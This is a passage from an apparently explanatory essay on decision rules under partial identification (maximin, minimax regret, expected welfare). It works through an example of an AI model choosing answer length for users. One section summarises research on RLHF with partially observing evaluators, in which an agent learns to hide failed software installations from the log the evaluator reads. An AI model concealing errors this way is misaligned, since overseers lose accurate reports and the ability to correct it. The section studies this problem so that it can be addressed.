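and every percentage point of contrarians makes it two points wider. With 5% contrarians, *s* lies between 0.35 and 0.70, and the contrast between full and brief answers runs from −6 to +8 units per user instead of −4 to +6. The trial does not reveal *d*, except that it cannot exceed 0.35. At that limit we are back at the earlier range of 0.05 to 1.

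Contrarians can also cast doubt on a decision that looked safe. Suppose 55% of users had chosen full answers under the brief default and 65% under the full one. Without contrarians, full answers would be better at every value of *s* in the range. If contrarians make up more than 5% of users, the range extends below one half and brief answers might be better. Goldin and Reck point out that a majority can choose one option under every default even though a majority prefers the other.

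We can still conclude that most users who choose steadily prefer full answers, whatever the share of contrarians. Among these steady users, the share who prefer full answers is (0.40 − *d*)/(0.75 − 2*d*), which is 53% when *d* is zero and rises as *d* increases.

The assumption about steady choices can fail too. Suppose some users turn down full answers under both defaults because they are impatient when they choose, and later regret it. Their choices don't change with the default, so an analyst would wrongly count them as preferring brief answers. Goldin and Reck's method can correct only for mistakes caused by the feature that the experiment varied.

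Goldin and Reck suggest learning about the default-followers by varying how carefully people choose without changing what they want, for instance by relaxing time pressure. Suppose that unhurried users chose full answers 45% of the time under the brief default and 62% under the full one. If there are no contrarians, 8% of all users have stopped following the default, and five in eight of them prefer full answers. The range for *s* would shrink to between 0.45 and 0.62. The method works only if the extra time makes people's choices more consistent across defaults without changing their preferences.

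In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) say that a person unambiguously chooses *x* over *y* if she never chooses *y* when *x* is available, whatever the default, the timing or the order of presentation. This definition makes no claims about hidden preferences. The resulting relation has no cycles, and it coincides with ordinary revealed preference when people choose consistently. A user who picks full answers under both defaults unambiguously chooses them over brief ones. For a user who follows the default, the relation ranks neither style above the other, and Bernheim and Rangel recommend accepting that ambiguity.

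Their approach lets an analyst exclude some choices as poor guides to welfare, but the choices themselves may not show which ones to exclude. If someone chooses one option a day ahead but another when the moment comes, the earlier choice might reflect calm judgement, or she might appreciate the reward properly only at the time. Goldin and Reck add that researchers usually see each person choose under only one default, so they cannot tell whose choices would change under a different one.

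### Letting people choose for themselves

A planner who knows neither people's preferences nor how often they err may still have to decide whether to let them choose. Manski and Sheshinski compare free choice with a mandate, which gives everyone the same option. Their example is the Perry Preschool Project, an experiment on preschool services, and they measure welfare by high school graduation. About 67% of children who received the services graduated, compared with 49% of those who did not, so the better mandate is preschool for all. But because the experiment assigned the services, it does not show how well parents would have chosen.

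If parents choose perfectly, free choice could bring the graduation rate to 100%, because every child who would fail to graduate with preschool might graduate without it. The graduation rates with and without preschool, 67% and 49%, add up to 116%, so at least 16% of children would graduate either way, even if parents choose as badly as possible. The graduation rate under free choice therefore lies somewhere between 16% and 100%.

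The mandate could therefore fall short of free choice by up to 33 percentage points, and free choice could fall short of the mandate by up to 51. A planner who wants to minimize the largest possible regret would choose the mandate. Now suppose the planner knows that parents either choose what is best for their child or choose in a way unrelated to what is best. In the worst case for free choice, all parents then decline preschool for unrelated reasons, and 49% of children graduate. The largest possible regret from free choice falls to 18 points, while the mandate's stays at 33, so the planner would let parents choose.

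The added assumption excludes the possibility that parents are systematically wrong, much as a modest assumption about Alice excludes the perfect minimizer. This is enough to reverse the recommendation, even if parents are not good at choosing.

The harm a mistake does matters as well as its frequency, so evidence that people choose inconsistently does not settle such cases. Manski and Sheshinski discuss an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in which people chose between programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When the descriptions counted lives saved, 72% chose the certain option over the gamble. When they counted deaths, 22% chose the certain option. Every programme would save 200 people on average, so someone who cares only about the average loses nothing by switching. The experiment therefore shows how easily wording changes choices, but not how much harm those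 changes do.

### Judging work that one sees only in part

People who compare the outputs of AI systems can also err because they do not see everything the system did. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a system on such comparisons, and its standard form assumes that the evaluator saw all the relevant behaviour. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study what happens when she sees only part of it. Let *G* be the true total reward of a course of events, *o* what the evaluator observes, and *B* her beliefs about what happened given what she observed. She then prefers *o* to *o*′ with probability

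logistic(*β*[(*BG*)(*o*) − (*BG*)(*o*′)]),

where (*BG*)(*o*) is the average reward she expects after seeing *o*.

In one of their examples, an AI agent installs software and can hide error messages from the log, which is all the evaluator reads. If a package is missing from the log, she cannot tell whether the agent skipped it or hid a failed installation. To add illustrative numbers, suppose skipping is worth 0, a visible failure −4 and a hidden failure −5. If she thinks a missing entry has a 10% chance of hiding a failure, she values it at −0.5. With *β* = 1 she will prefer the missing entry to the visible failure about 97% of the time, so the agent learns to hide errors. She would usually prefer the visible failure only if she thought the chance of a hidden one was above 80%.

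An evaluator can also be too suspicious. If a successful installation leaves no message and she assumes that nothing happened, the agent learns to print long logs that she would rather not read. Lang and colleagues prove that standard training can go wrong in two basic ways when events fully determine what the evaluator sees. If it favours a policy that is not truly optimal over one that is, the favoured policy either makes her overestimate its results more or gives up real value to stop her underestimating them.

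If the agent knows the evaluator's beliefs exactly, it can infer the rewards from her choices, but some ambiguity may remain. For example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent silenced error messages. If the evaluator thinks the two cases are equally likely and values the log at 6, both might be worth 6, or silencing might be worth 11 and not silencing 1, because her choices reveal only the average. In general, the comparisons determine *G* up to a constant and any change that averages to zero under her beliefs.

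Lang and colleagues tested this correction with a simulated evaluator in four versions of their examples. Standard training failed in all four, while training that accounted for the evaluator's beliefs found the best policy in three. They attributed one of those three successes to luck, because the theory left the reward ambiguous in that case. The problems were tiny, and the researchers had specified the evaluator's beliefs themselves.

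### Which beliefs the agent has to know

Nobody could write down an evaluator's beliefs about every possible sequence of events, so Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe them through a limited set of features that the evaluator cares about, such as "the task is finished" or "the agent hid an error". They assume that each feature adds a fixed amount of value per unit. The agent must know which features are actually present in each sequence of events and which ones the evaluator believes are present from each observation.

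Suppose she gives 5 points to a clip in which she believes the task is finished with no hidden error, and 2 points to one in which she believes it is finished with a hidden error. Finishing is then worth 5 and hiding an error −3. The agent can infer that an unfinished task with a hidden error is worth −3, although she never judged one. This works even if she was wrong about the clips, as long as the agent knows what she believed. But if she never suspects a hidden error in anything she sees, the agent can't learn how much she minds one, however much feedback she gives.

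Lang and Forré's general condition is that the true features of every possible course of events must be a weighted combination of the features that the person giving feedback believes she has seen. When this holds, her feedback determines the value of everything that can happen. The agent can use different features from hers if its model can represent every combination of values and feedback that hers allows and leaves no ambiguity of its own. Lang and Forré suggest building such models from the internal representations of large AI models, but they have not tested this preliminary proposal in experiments.

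A different method deals with evaluators who see the behaviour correctly but are wrong about what will follow. The regret model of Knox and colleagues can misidentify what such evaluators value. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives an example in which a person wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly and wrongly believes that leaving the grid on the left brings it back on the right, near the treasure. She therefore prefers to see it go left. An agent that knows the true layout, and assumes that she does too, infers that she values the left side for itself.

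Marklund and Van Roy propose that people judge a stretch of behaviour by the rewards in it plus the value they expect to follow:

*r*(*s*<sub>0</sub>, *a*<sub>0</sub>) + … + *r*(*s*<sub>*T*−1</sub>, *a*<sub>*T*−1</sub>) + *V*(*s*<sub>*T*</sub>).

The agent learns *r* and *V* together. It can infer *V* from comparisons between positions alone, and then infer the reward for a step from comparisons that include that step. The mistake about the grid ends up in *V*, so the agent can discard *V* and keep *r*. Marklund and Van Roy prove that *r* then ranks possible futures as the person would. The proof requires that her expectations, even if wrong, come from one consistent picture of how events unfold, and that in this picture, where a stretch ends has no permanent effect.

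### When the model is nearly right

Any model of human beliefs or mistakes will be somewhat wrong, so it matters how much those errors affect the inferred rewards. Lang and colleagues prove a bound for evaluators with a partial view. If knowing their exact beliefs would identify the rewards up to a constant, then a small error in the assumed beliefs causes at most a proportional error in the inferred rewards. But the proportionality factor can be very large when the evaluator's beliefs barely distinguish one outcome from another.

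Suppose a good outcome is worth 10 and a bad one 0, and an evaluator scores two logs by the expected value of the outcome given each log. If she thinks the good outcome has a 95% chance given one log and a 5% chance given the other, her scores differ by 9. An agent that thinks her probabilities are 92% and 8% infers that the outcomes differ in value by 9/0.84, or about 10.7, which is close to the true difference of 10. If her probabilities are 55% and 45%, her scores differ by only 1. An agent that makes the same three-point error, and thinks they are 52% and 48%, infers a difference of 25. With a six-point error, it would think they are 49% and 51% and infer that the bad outcome is better by 50.

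An agent that is wrong about how people choose, rather than what they believe, can also draw wrong inferences about rewards. Lang and colleagues cite earlier work by Skalse and Abate on this point. Suppose the brief answer always appears on the left, and people have a slight habit of picking the left one, so they choose it 52.5% of the time when both answers are equally good. An agent that assumes Boltzmann choices with *β* = 1 and no such habit will overestimate the value of brief answers by 0.1. The loss from a single choice is at most 0.1, because the agent errs only when full answers are better by less than that. Over a hundred such choices, the loss could reach 10.

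## What do minimax regret, maximin and expected welfare recommend?

Better data and better models of human error can shrink the identified set, but eventually the developers have to choose with the set they have. They need a rule for choosing because the share *s* of users who prefer full answers is between 0.40 and 0.65, so full answers may be better than brief ones by up to 6 units per user or worse by up to 4.

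Write *w*(*a*, *s*) for the welfare from action *a* in state *s*. The three best-known rules are:

| Rule | Formula |
|---|---|
| Expected welfare | max<sub>*a*</sub> E<sub>*π*</sub>[*w*(*a*, *s*)] |
| Maximin | max<sub>*a*</sub> min<sub>*s*</sub> *w*(*a*, *s*) |
| Minimax regret | min<sub>*a*</sub> max<sub>*s*</sub> [max<sub>*b*</sub> *w*(*b*, *s*) − *w*(*a*, *s*)] |

The expected welfare rule, also called the Bayesian rule, needs a prior *π* over the states. The other two need only the list of possible states. In the last row, *b* runs over all available actions, so the expression in square brackets is the regret of *a* in state *s*.

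The rules can recommend different treatments, as a hypothetical cancer example from Manski's *Statistical Inference for Statistical Decisions* (2019) shows. Patients live for one year on average with the existing treatment. With a new one they would live for either four months or five years on average, and nobody knows which. Manski uses these numbers to compare statistical tests, but suppose a hospital has to choose one treatment for everyone. Maximin recommends the existing treatment, because one year is better than four months. Minimax regret recommends the new one, because patients would lose eight months on average if the hospital wrongly adopted it and four years if the hospital wrongly rejected it. The expected welfare rule recommends the new treatment if the probability that average survival would be five years is above one in seven.

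### Where the rules come from

Maximizing an average is the oldest of these ideas, and Manski traces it to the 1700s. Abraham Wald proposed a worst-case rule for statistical problems in 1939. Giocoli (2011), in *From Wald to Savage*, recounts how Wald came to describe a statistical decision as a game against Nature, in which the statistician picks the action and Nature picks the state. Wald thought that someone who knows nothing about Nature's choice might reasonably behave "as if Nature wanted to maximize the risk", though he did not believe that Nature was hostile. Wald (1949), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, used theorems about two-person games in which one player's gain is the other's loss to prove that worst-case solutions exist under weak conditions.

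Leonard Savage reviewed Wald's 1950 book and pointed out that Wald had not separated two meanings of "loss". A loss could be a low income, or the gap between a person's income and the most she could have earned in the same state of the world. Maximin, which Savage called "ultrapessimistic", guards against the lowest income, while minimax regret guards against the largest gap. Savage later turned to expected utility. In 1954 he proved that anyone whose choices satisfy certain axioms acts as if she were maximizing expected utility, using her own probabilities.

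Minimax regret and maximin agree when the best achievable welfare is the same in every state. In *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, Manski (2009) describes a fatal disease with two treatments, only one of which works. Nobody knows which one, and taking both is fatal. The right treatment would save everyone in either state, so regret is the share of people who die. Both rules give each treatment to half the population, and half survive for certain. The expected welfare rule gives everyone the treatment that is more likely to work.

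Manski began applying this kind of decision theory to the choice of treatments in the early 2000s. According to Opocher's review *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026), most theoretical work on policy choice since then has taken the worst-case approach, usually measuring loss by regret. No published study applies the resulting formulas to the trial of brief and full answers, but they require only the range of the welfare contrast.

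### Deriving the minimax-regret share

Suppose the agent randomly assigns a new action to a share *δ* of the population and the old action to the rest. The welfare from the new action minus the welfare from the old one lies between −*l* and +*u*, where *l* and *u* are both positive.

If the new action is better by some amount *c*, the agent should have given it to everyone. The share 1 − *δ* who did not receive it each lose *c* on average, so the regret is (1 − *δ*)*c*. This is largest when *c* = *u*. If the new action is worse by *c*, the share *δ* who received it lose *c* each, and the regret is *δc*. This is largest when *c* = *l*. Over the whole identified set, the largest regret is therefore the greater of

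(1 − *δ*)*u* and *δl*.

A higher *δ* reduces the first amount and increases the second. Whenever they differ, the agent can reduce the greater one by changing *δ*, so the best share makes them equal:

(1 − *δ*)*u* = *δl*

*u* = *δ*(*u* + *l*)

*δ* = *u*/(*u* + *l*).

Putting this share back into *δl* gives a largest regret of *ul*/(*u* + *l*).

In the running example, *u* is 6 and *l* is 4. Minimax regret gives full answers to 60% of users and brief answers to the other 40%, and the largest regret is 24/10 = 2.4 units per user. The largest regret would be 4 units per user if everyone got full answers and 6 if everyone got brief answers.

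Opocher suggests reading regret as the cost of compensating people for the planner's mistakes. If brief answers turn out to be better by 4 units, the developers would owe 4 units to each of the 60% of users who received full answers. If full answers are better by 6 units, they would owe 6 units to each of the 40% who received brief ones. In both cases, the compensation averages 2.4 units across all users.

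Savage defended the rule as a compromise within a group whose members disagree about the state. In Giocoli's account, Savage wanted to minimize "the greatest violence done to anyone's opinion". Suppose one developer is sure that *s* is 0.65 and another is sure it is 0.40. If they commit to full answers, the first developer believes they are giving up nothing and the second believes they are giving up 4 units per user. With the 60–40 split, each believes they are giving up 2.4 units per user.

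Splitting always has a lower largest regret than committing to either action, but never less than half the largest regret of the safer action. The share of users receiving full answers depends only on the ratio of *u* to *l*, so measuring welfare in different units would not change it. It does change if the two kinds of user have different amounts at stake. If those who prefer full answers gained 25 units from getting them, while the others still gained 20 from brief ones, the contrast would run from −2 to +9.25 and the share would rise to 82%.

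### Separate bounds on two actions

Manski gives a general version of this formula for two actions, A and B. Let *M*(B) be the largest amount by which B could be better than A, and *M*(A) the largest amount by which A could be better than B. The share that should receive B is

*δ* = *M*(B) / [*M*(A) + *M*(B)].

Often the agent has a range for each action instead of a range for the contrast. Suppose the welfare from A lies between *L*<sub>A</sub> and *U*<sub>A</sub>, and the welfare from B between *L*<sub>B</sub> and *U*<sub>B</sub>. If A could be at its worst while B is at its best, and the other way round, the formula becomes

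*δ* = (*U*<sub>B</sub> − *L*<sub>A</sub>) / [(*U*<sub>B</sub> − *L*<sub>A</sub>) + (*U*<sub>A</sub> − *L*<sub>B</sub>)].

When A is a default of known value *W*, both of its bounds equal *W*, and the share simplifies to (*U*<sub>B</sub> − *W*)/(*U*<sub>B</sub> − *L*<sub>B</sub>).

In the running example, brief answers yield between 7 and 12 units per user, and full answers between 8 and 13. Brief answers are at their worst and full answers at their best when *s* is 0.65, and the reverse is true when *s* is 0.40. The formula therefore applies and gives 6/(6 + 4), or 60%, as before.

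The condition about opposite extremes matters when something affects both actions together. Suppose the assistant's accuracy adds the same amount, between 0 and 10 units, to brief and full answers alike. The ranges become 7 to 22 for brief answers and 8 to 23 for full ones, and the formula with separate bounds would give 16/30, or about 53%. But the added amount cancels in the contrast, which still runs from −4 to +6, so the correct share is still 60%. An agent that knows how the two actions vary together should use the contrast.

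Sometimes the agent cannot split and has to give everyone the same action. Giving everyone A then risks a regret of *U*<sub>B</sub> − *L*<sub>A</sub>, and giving everyone B risks *U*<sub>A</sub> − *L*<sub>B</sub>. Minimax regret selects A if

*U*<sub>B</sub> − *L*<sub>A</sub> < *U*<sub>A</sub> − *L*<sub>B</sub>

and B if the inequality goes the other way. (Manski's 2026 paper prints the same inequality for both cases by mistake.) Rearranging the terms gives *L*<sub>B</sub> + *U*<sub>B</sub> < *L*<sub>A</sub> + *U*<sub>A</sub>, so the rule simply picks the action whose range has the higher midpoint. Maximin picks the action with the higher lower bound.

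In the running example, the three rules disagree only if the assistant can split users, treating some differently from others. Without splitting, all three happen to favour full answers. Minimax regret favours them because their midpoint is higher (10.5 against 9.5), and maximin because their lower bound is higher (8 against 7). Expected welfare also favours them under a uniform prior on *s*, which treats every value in the range as equally likely.

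### The running example with splitting

The table shows what four possible shares would achieve, in units per user. The last column averages over the uniform prior.

| Share given full answers | Welfare if *s* = 0.40 | Welfare if *s* = 0.65 | Lowest welfare | Largest regret | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 10 | 10 | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| 60% | 9.6 | 10.6 | 9.6 | 2.4 | 10.1 |
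| 100% | 8 | 13 | 8 | 4 | 10.5 |

Maximin chooses the 50–50 split, which guarantees 10 units. Minimax regret chooses 60%, and the expected welfare rule gives everyone full answers.

The maximin result may look surprising, since Manski shows that maximin does not split when the welfare from each action can vary independently. Suppose the developers knew only that brief answers are worth 7 to 12 units and full ones 8 to 13, with any combination possible. The worst state for every split would then be the one where brief answers are worth 7 and full ones 8. Giving full answers to a share *δ* of people would guarantee 7(1 − *δ*) + 8*δ* = 7 + *δ* units, which is highest when everyone gets full answers.

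That state cannot occur in the running example, because each user who loses from one style gains from the other. The values of the two styles always add up to 20, and welfare with a share *δ* is

20*sδ* + 20(1 − *s*)(1 − *δ*) = 10 + 10(2*s* − 1)(2*δ* − 1).

At *δ* = 0.5 the last term is zero, so welfare is 10 units in every state. Welfare falls below 10 if the assistant gives more full answers than that and most users prefer brief ones, or if it gives fewer and most users prefer full ones.

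Maximin therefore recommends an even split whenever *s* could be on either side of one half, however lopsided the range is. If *s* were between 0.49 and 0.95, full answers could be at most 0.4 units worse or as much as 18 units better. Maximin would still split users evenly, while minimax regret would give full answers to about 98% of them.

### Why the expected welfare rule commits

Let *α* be the welfare from giving everyone brief answers and *β* the welfare from giving everyone full ones. With a prior over the states, the expected welfare from a share *δ* is

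E[*α*] + *δ*(E[*β*] − E[*α*]).

This is a straight line in *δ*, so it is highest at the end where everyone gets the action with the higher average. If the averages are equal, the line is flat and all shares are equally good. Under the uniform prior, *s* has a mean of 0.525 and the contrast has a mean of +1, so everyone gets full answers.

Only the mean of the prior matters here. A developer who is almost certain that *s* is 0.525 makes the same choice as one who considers every value in the range equally likely. But a small change in the mean can reverse the choice for every user. Under the uniform prior, *f*, the fraction of default-followers who would be better off with full answers, has a mean of 0.5. A developer who suspects that people who ignore settings also dislike long answers might put the mean at 0.3. The mean of *s* is then 0.475, the average contrast is −1, and everyone gets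 brief answers. The choice switches when the mean of *f* is 0.4, and the trial cannot measure *f*.

The straight line comes from the assumption that welfare is the plain average of users' benefits. Manski also considers planners who care about some increasing function of that average, such as its logarithm, which makes a shortfall weigh more than an equal gain. This doesn't affect maximin, which uses only the order of outcomes. Minimax regret still splits, with a share of

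*U*<sub>A</sub>(*U*<sub>B</sub> − *L*<sub>A</sub>) / [*U*<sub>A</sub>(*U*<sub>B</sub> − *L*<sub>A</sub>) + *U*<sub>B</sub>(*U*<sub>A</sub> − *L*<sub>B</sub>)]

for the logarithm, or 72/124 in the running example, which is about 58%. The expected welfare rule can split under such a function, but it need not. With the logarithm and the uniform prior, it still gives everyone full answers.

### More than two actions

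With more than two actions, minimax regret can select one that is not the best in any state. Suppose the assistant has to treat all users alike but can also write medium-length answers, worth 9.5 units to everyone. Medium answers are never best, because either brief or full answers are worth at least 10 in every state. But they fall short of the best style by at most 3.5 units, which happens when *s* is 0.65 and full answers are worth 13. Full answers can fall short by 4 and brief ones by 6, so minimax regret selects medium answers. Maximin also selects them, because full answers can be worth as little as 8 and brief ones as little as 7. The expected welfare rule never does, since either brief or full answers average at least 10 under any prior. If the assistant could treat users differently, an even mix of brief and full answers would yield 10 in every state and would dominate medium ones.

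Manski found something similar in a study of drug doses. Trials usually test only a few doses, but doctors often find it credible that a higher dose works better against the disease and causes more side effects. That assumption bounds the results of untested doses. In Manski's calculations, a clinician who treats one patient at a time and minimizes maximum regret sometimes chooses a dose that no trial has tested.

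To apply minimax regret, the agent finds, for each action *a* and each alternative *b*, the state in which *b* beats *a* by the most. The largest of these margins across all alternatives to *a* is the maximum regret of *a*, and the agent chooses the action with the smallest maximum regret. With four doses, the agent must solve twelve problems, one for each ordered pair. In Manski's setting, each is a linear programme, a kind of optimization problem that standard software can solve.

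### The least favourable prior

Minimax regret does not require a prior, but its choice is also one that the expected welfare rule allows under a particular prior. Suppose the developers consider only the two extreme states, and give a probability *p* to full answers being better by 6 units and 1 − *p* to their being worse by 4. The average contrast is zero when

6*p* − 4(1 − *p*) = 0,

which gives *p* = 0.4. With this prior, the expected regret from any share *δ* is

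0.4 × 6(1 − *δ*) + 0.6 × 4*δ* = 2.4.

Every split, including 60%, is therefore equally good on average. In general, the probability on +*u* is *l*/(*u* + *l*), and the share that receives the new action is *u*/(*u* + *l*).

This also proves that no other share improves on the minimax-regret choice. An average cannot exceed the largest value in it, so if a share's expected regret is 2.4 under some prior, its largest regret must be at least 2.4. This holds for every share, and a share of 60% never has a regret above 2.4. Opocher describes the same two steps as a general way to prove that a rule is minimax. One calculates the rule's largest regret, then constructs states in which no other rule can do better.

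Statisticians call this prior least favourable because it makes the lowest achievable expected regret as high as possible. With any other value of *p*, the developers could get a lower expected regret by giving everyone the same kind of answer. If *p* were 0.2, brief answers for everyone would have an expected regret of 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. If *p* were 0.6, full answers for everyone would have one of 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. A hostile Nature in Wald's game would therefore choose *p* = 0.4.

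Under the prior, every share gives an expected welfare of 10, so the expected welfare rule is indifferent among them. The prior alone therefore does not lead to the 60% share, and the even split that maximin selects is just as acceptable under this rule. The 60% share stands out because its regret is the same in both extreme states, so Nature would gain nothing by changing *p*.

Wald proved that minimax solutions are also Bayesian solutions under fairly general conditions. Giocoli quotes his remark that he used the priors in these solutions "merely as mathematical tools", and Wald did not conclude that a decision maker should believe them. The developers have no evidence that full answers have a 40% chance of being better, and they can use minimax regret without believing it.

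The same tool helps with harder problems, including those with evidence from a finite trial. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) describes how the economist Jörg Stoye proved a minimax-regret rule for two treatments by using a prior with two equally likely states. A different treatment is better in each state, by the same margin. For trials with more treatments, *Selecting the Best Arm in One-Shot Multi-Arm RCTs* (2025) shows that a least favourable prior needs no more states than there are treatments. A researcher comparing five treatments can therefore look for a prior on at most five states instead of searching every possible distribution.

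## What are the objections to each decision rule?

Each of the three rules sometimes leads to choices that are hard to accept. Minimax regret, for example, can change the agent's choice between two actions when a third becomes available, even if the agent would never take the third.

### An option that nobody takes

Suppose two states are possible and an agent must choose one action for everyone, without randomizing. At first it can choose only A or B, and later C also becomes available.

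| Action | Welfare in state 1 | Welfare in state 2 | Largest regret without C | Largest regret with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| C | −5 | 13 | – | 11 |

Without C, minimax regret selects B, because B falls short of the best achievable result by at most 5 units and A by as much as 6. Adding C raises the best achievable result in state 2 from 10 to 13, so B now falls short by 8 units there. A's largest regret is still 6 units, in state 1. The agent therefore switches from B to A, even though C has the largest regret and so is not selected.

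The switch violates an axiom called independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that adding an option never change the order of the existing ones. The other two rules satisfy it. Maximin selects B with or without C. The expected welfare rule ranks A above B whenever state 1 has a probability below 5/11, whatever else is available. Under minimax regret, removing an option can also change the order of those that remain. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) gives an example in which a player is indifferent among three actions, but strictly prefers one of them once another is removed.

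Such reversals are easy to produce. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) proves that any action that is best in at least one state can become the minimax-regret choice if someone adds an option with suitable results. Whoever controls the list of options could therefore influence what the agent chooses. Splitting reduces the effect but does not remove it. In the example, minimax regret would give A to 45% of people when C is not an option and to 73% when it is, even though no one would ever be given C.

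Defenders of the rule can reply that C is relevant, because it shows how much better the agent could do in state 2. Manski finds a decision with small maximum regret appealing because it is "uniformly near optimal across all states", and whether a decision is near optimal depends on what else the agent could have done. Only an option that is strictly best in some state can change the regrets of the others. *Maximin Safety* (2015) points out that minimax regret is therefore immune to the decoy effect, in which shoppers switch to a product because a clearly worse version is offered beside it.

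This defence works only if every option on the list is available. If the developers could never carry out C, including it would switch the agent's choice from B to A for no good reason.

In *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, Stoye (2011) treats the reversals as a behavioural sign of ambiguity. They cannot occur when the agent has a single prior, because minimizing expected regret is then the same as maximizing expected welfare.

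### How strongly people care

Minimax regret compares losses across states, so it needs to know how much is at stake in each. The running example assumes that every user gains 20 units from the preferred style. Suppose instead that users who prefer full answers gain 40 units from them, while the others still gain 20 from brief ones. The contrast between full and brief answers becomes

40*s* − 20(1 − *s*) = 60*s* − 20,

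which runs from +4 to +19, so full answers are better in every state. If the users who prefer brief answers are the ones who gain 40, the contrast runs from −16 to −1 and brief answers are better in every state. The trial would produce the same percentages in all these cases, because it records which style people choose and not how much they care.

The expected welfare rule has the same difficulty, since it averages the same numbers. So does an agent that compares several candidate reward functions, because multiplying a reward function by a positive constant changes the losses but not the optimal behaviour. Suppose full answers are 6 units better than brief ones under one candidate, and brief answers are 4 units better under another. Minimax regret then gives full answers to 60% of users. If the second candidate's numbers were ten times as large, that share would fall to 6/46, or about 13%.

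Economists usually assume a common scale for welfare. Manski notes that a utilitarian welfare function adds up "interpersonally comparable cardinal personal welfares", which are numbers whose differences mean the same thing for everyone. Developers could try to obtain such numbers in several ways, each with its own assumption.

| Way to fix the scale | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Set the best available outcome to 1 and the worst to 0 under every candidate preference | The same amount is at stake under each candidate |
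| Measure how much people would pay | A dollar is worth the same to everyone |
| Infer the stakes from how often people choose the worse option | Everyone is equally reliable |
| Ask people in a survey | Answers are comparable, and respondents resemble the people the agent serves |

The first method is simple, but it can make all three rules depend on which options are available, because adding an option may change the best or worst available outcome. The third method requires the reliability *β* from the Boltzmann model, which cannot be inferred from choices alone.

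Medical economists use a version of the fourth rule. They ask patients what they would choose if they had various illnesses and side effects, then combine the answers with trial results. Manski points out that these patients are usually not the ones in the trial. The calculation is valid if the average value people place on each outcome is unrelated to which outcomes they experience. It would be wrong if, for instance, the patients most likely to suffer a side effect also minded it most.

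If none of these assumptions is credible, the agent can treat the scale as unknown too. Suppose the developers know only that users who prefer full answers gain between 20 and 40 units from them, while the others gain 20 from brief ones. The contrast then ranges from −4 to +19, and an agent using minimax regret gives full answers to 19/23 of users, or about 83%. This approach still requires credible limits on the gain.

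### Looking only at the worst case

Savage objected to maximin because it ranks actions only by their worst results. Suppose one action yields 5 units in both states, and another yields 4.9 in one state and 100 in the other. Maximin selects the first, giving up a possible gain of 95 units to avoid a possible loss of 0.1.

In less extreme cases, the choice may reasonably depend on how cautious the decision-maker is. In *Individualized Decision-Making Under Partial Identification*, Cui (2021) imagines a slot machine with two arms, one paying between 0.1 and 0.8 and the other between 0.3 and 0.5. Someone who knew only that the first arm could pay up to 0.5 more (0.8 − 0.3) or up to 0.4 less (0.5 − 0.1) than the second would probably pull the first. Someone who also knew each arm's range might prefer the second, which guarantees at least 0.3. Cui concludes that no rule is optimal by every criterion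 in such problems.

Maximin is also sensitive to differences between states that no action can affect. In the first example of this section, it selects B over A because B guarantees at least 5 units. If state 1 were 20 units better whatever the agent did, A would yield 20 units in state 1 and 10 in state 2, while B would yield 26 and 5, so maximin would select A. B would still be better than A by 6 units in state 1 and worse by 5 in state 2, so the choices under minimax regret and expected welfare would not change.

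In *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026), the loss from a path of interest rates includes a term that depends on how the economy works but not on the path. This term can affect which path has the smallest worst-case loss, but it doesn't affect regret, because calculating regret subtracts it.

Learned reward functions have a similar problem, because behaviour cannot reveal the constant that potential shaping adds to every policy's total reward. This constant does not affect minimax regret, but it can change a maximin agent's choice unless someone sets a common zero point for all the candidate reward functions.

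Maximin is reasonable when an opponent chooses the state after seeing the action, as when an attacker looks for the weakest part of a security system. It also suits an agent that has promised a minimum level of welfare and gets little value from exceeding it. Neither condition usually holds in treatment choice. *Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (Aradillas Fernández, Montiel Olea and colleagues, 2024) cites Savage and several later papers for the finding that maximin gives trivial recommendations there, such as ignoring the trial data.

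### Beliefs that data cannot revise

The expected welfare rule avoids these problems but needs a prior. In most statistical problems, the choice of prior matters less as data accumulate. For example, two doctors who disagree about a drug's cure rate will come to agree after treating enough patients. But under partial identification, some disagreements don't shrink however much data we collect.

Bayes' rule shows why. Let *Y* be the data and *s*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>2</sub> two states. The relative probability of the states after seeing the data is

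*π*(*s*<sub>1</sub> | *Y*) / *π*(*s*<sub>2</sub> | *Y*) = [*p*(*Y* | *s*<sub>1</sub>) / *p*(*Y* | *s*<sub>2</sub>)] × [*π*(*s*<sub>1</sub>) / *π*(*s*<sub>2</sub>)].

The first bracket measures how much better one state predicts the data than the other. Two states in the same identified set predict the same data, so this bracket equals 1 and their relative probability stays at its prior value. The trial data can change the developers' beliefs about the 40% and 65% figures, but not their beliefs about default-followers' tastes given those figures.

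One of the developers puts the mean of *f*, the fraction of default-followers who would be better off with full answers, at 0.5, and another puts it at 0.3. If their beliefs about *f* do not depend on the two percentages, they will still disagree after a million more users, and each would give every user the style that the other rejects. According to Lim (2026), in *Partially Identified Ambiguity*, this lack of learning is why Bayesian decisions can be so sensitive to the prior.

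A prior that looks neutral does not solve the problem. The uniform prior favours full answers, but a developer might instead give equal weight to two explanations. One is that default-followers have the same tastes as everyone else, which makes *f* about 0.53. The other is that they all dislike long answers, which makes *f* 0. The mean of *f* is then about 0.27, which favours brief answers by 1.3 units per user.

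### The Bayesian reply

Bayesians can reply that the agent cannot avoid taking a position. Giving everyone full answers makes sense on average only if the mean of *f* is at least 0.4, so the developers might as well state their belief and let others criticize it. Bayesians also appeal to coherence, since Savage's theorem derives their rule from axioms about choice, while the other rules break at least one requirement that many people find reasonable. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) draws on Stoye's work to compare decision rules by their axioms. The table gives the main differences.

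| Requirement | Expected welfare | Maximin | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding an option never changes the order of the others | Yes | Yes | No |
| Adding an option that is never strictly best does not change the order of the others | Yes | Yes | Yes |
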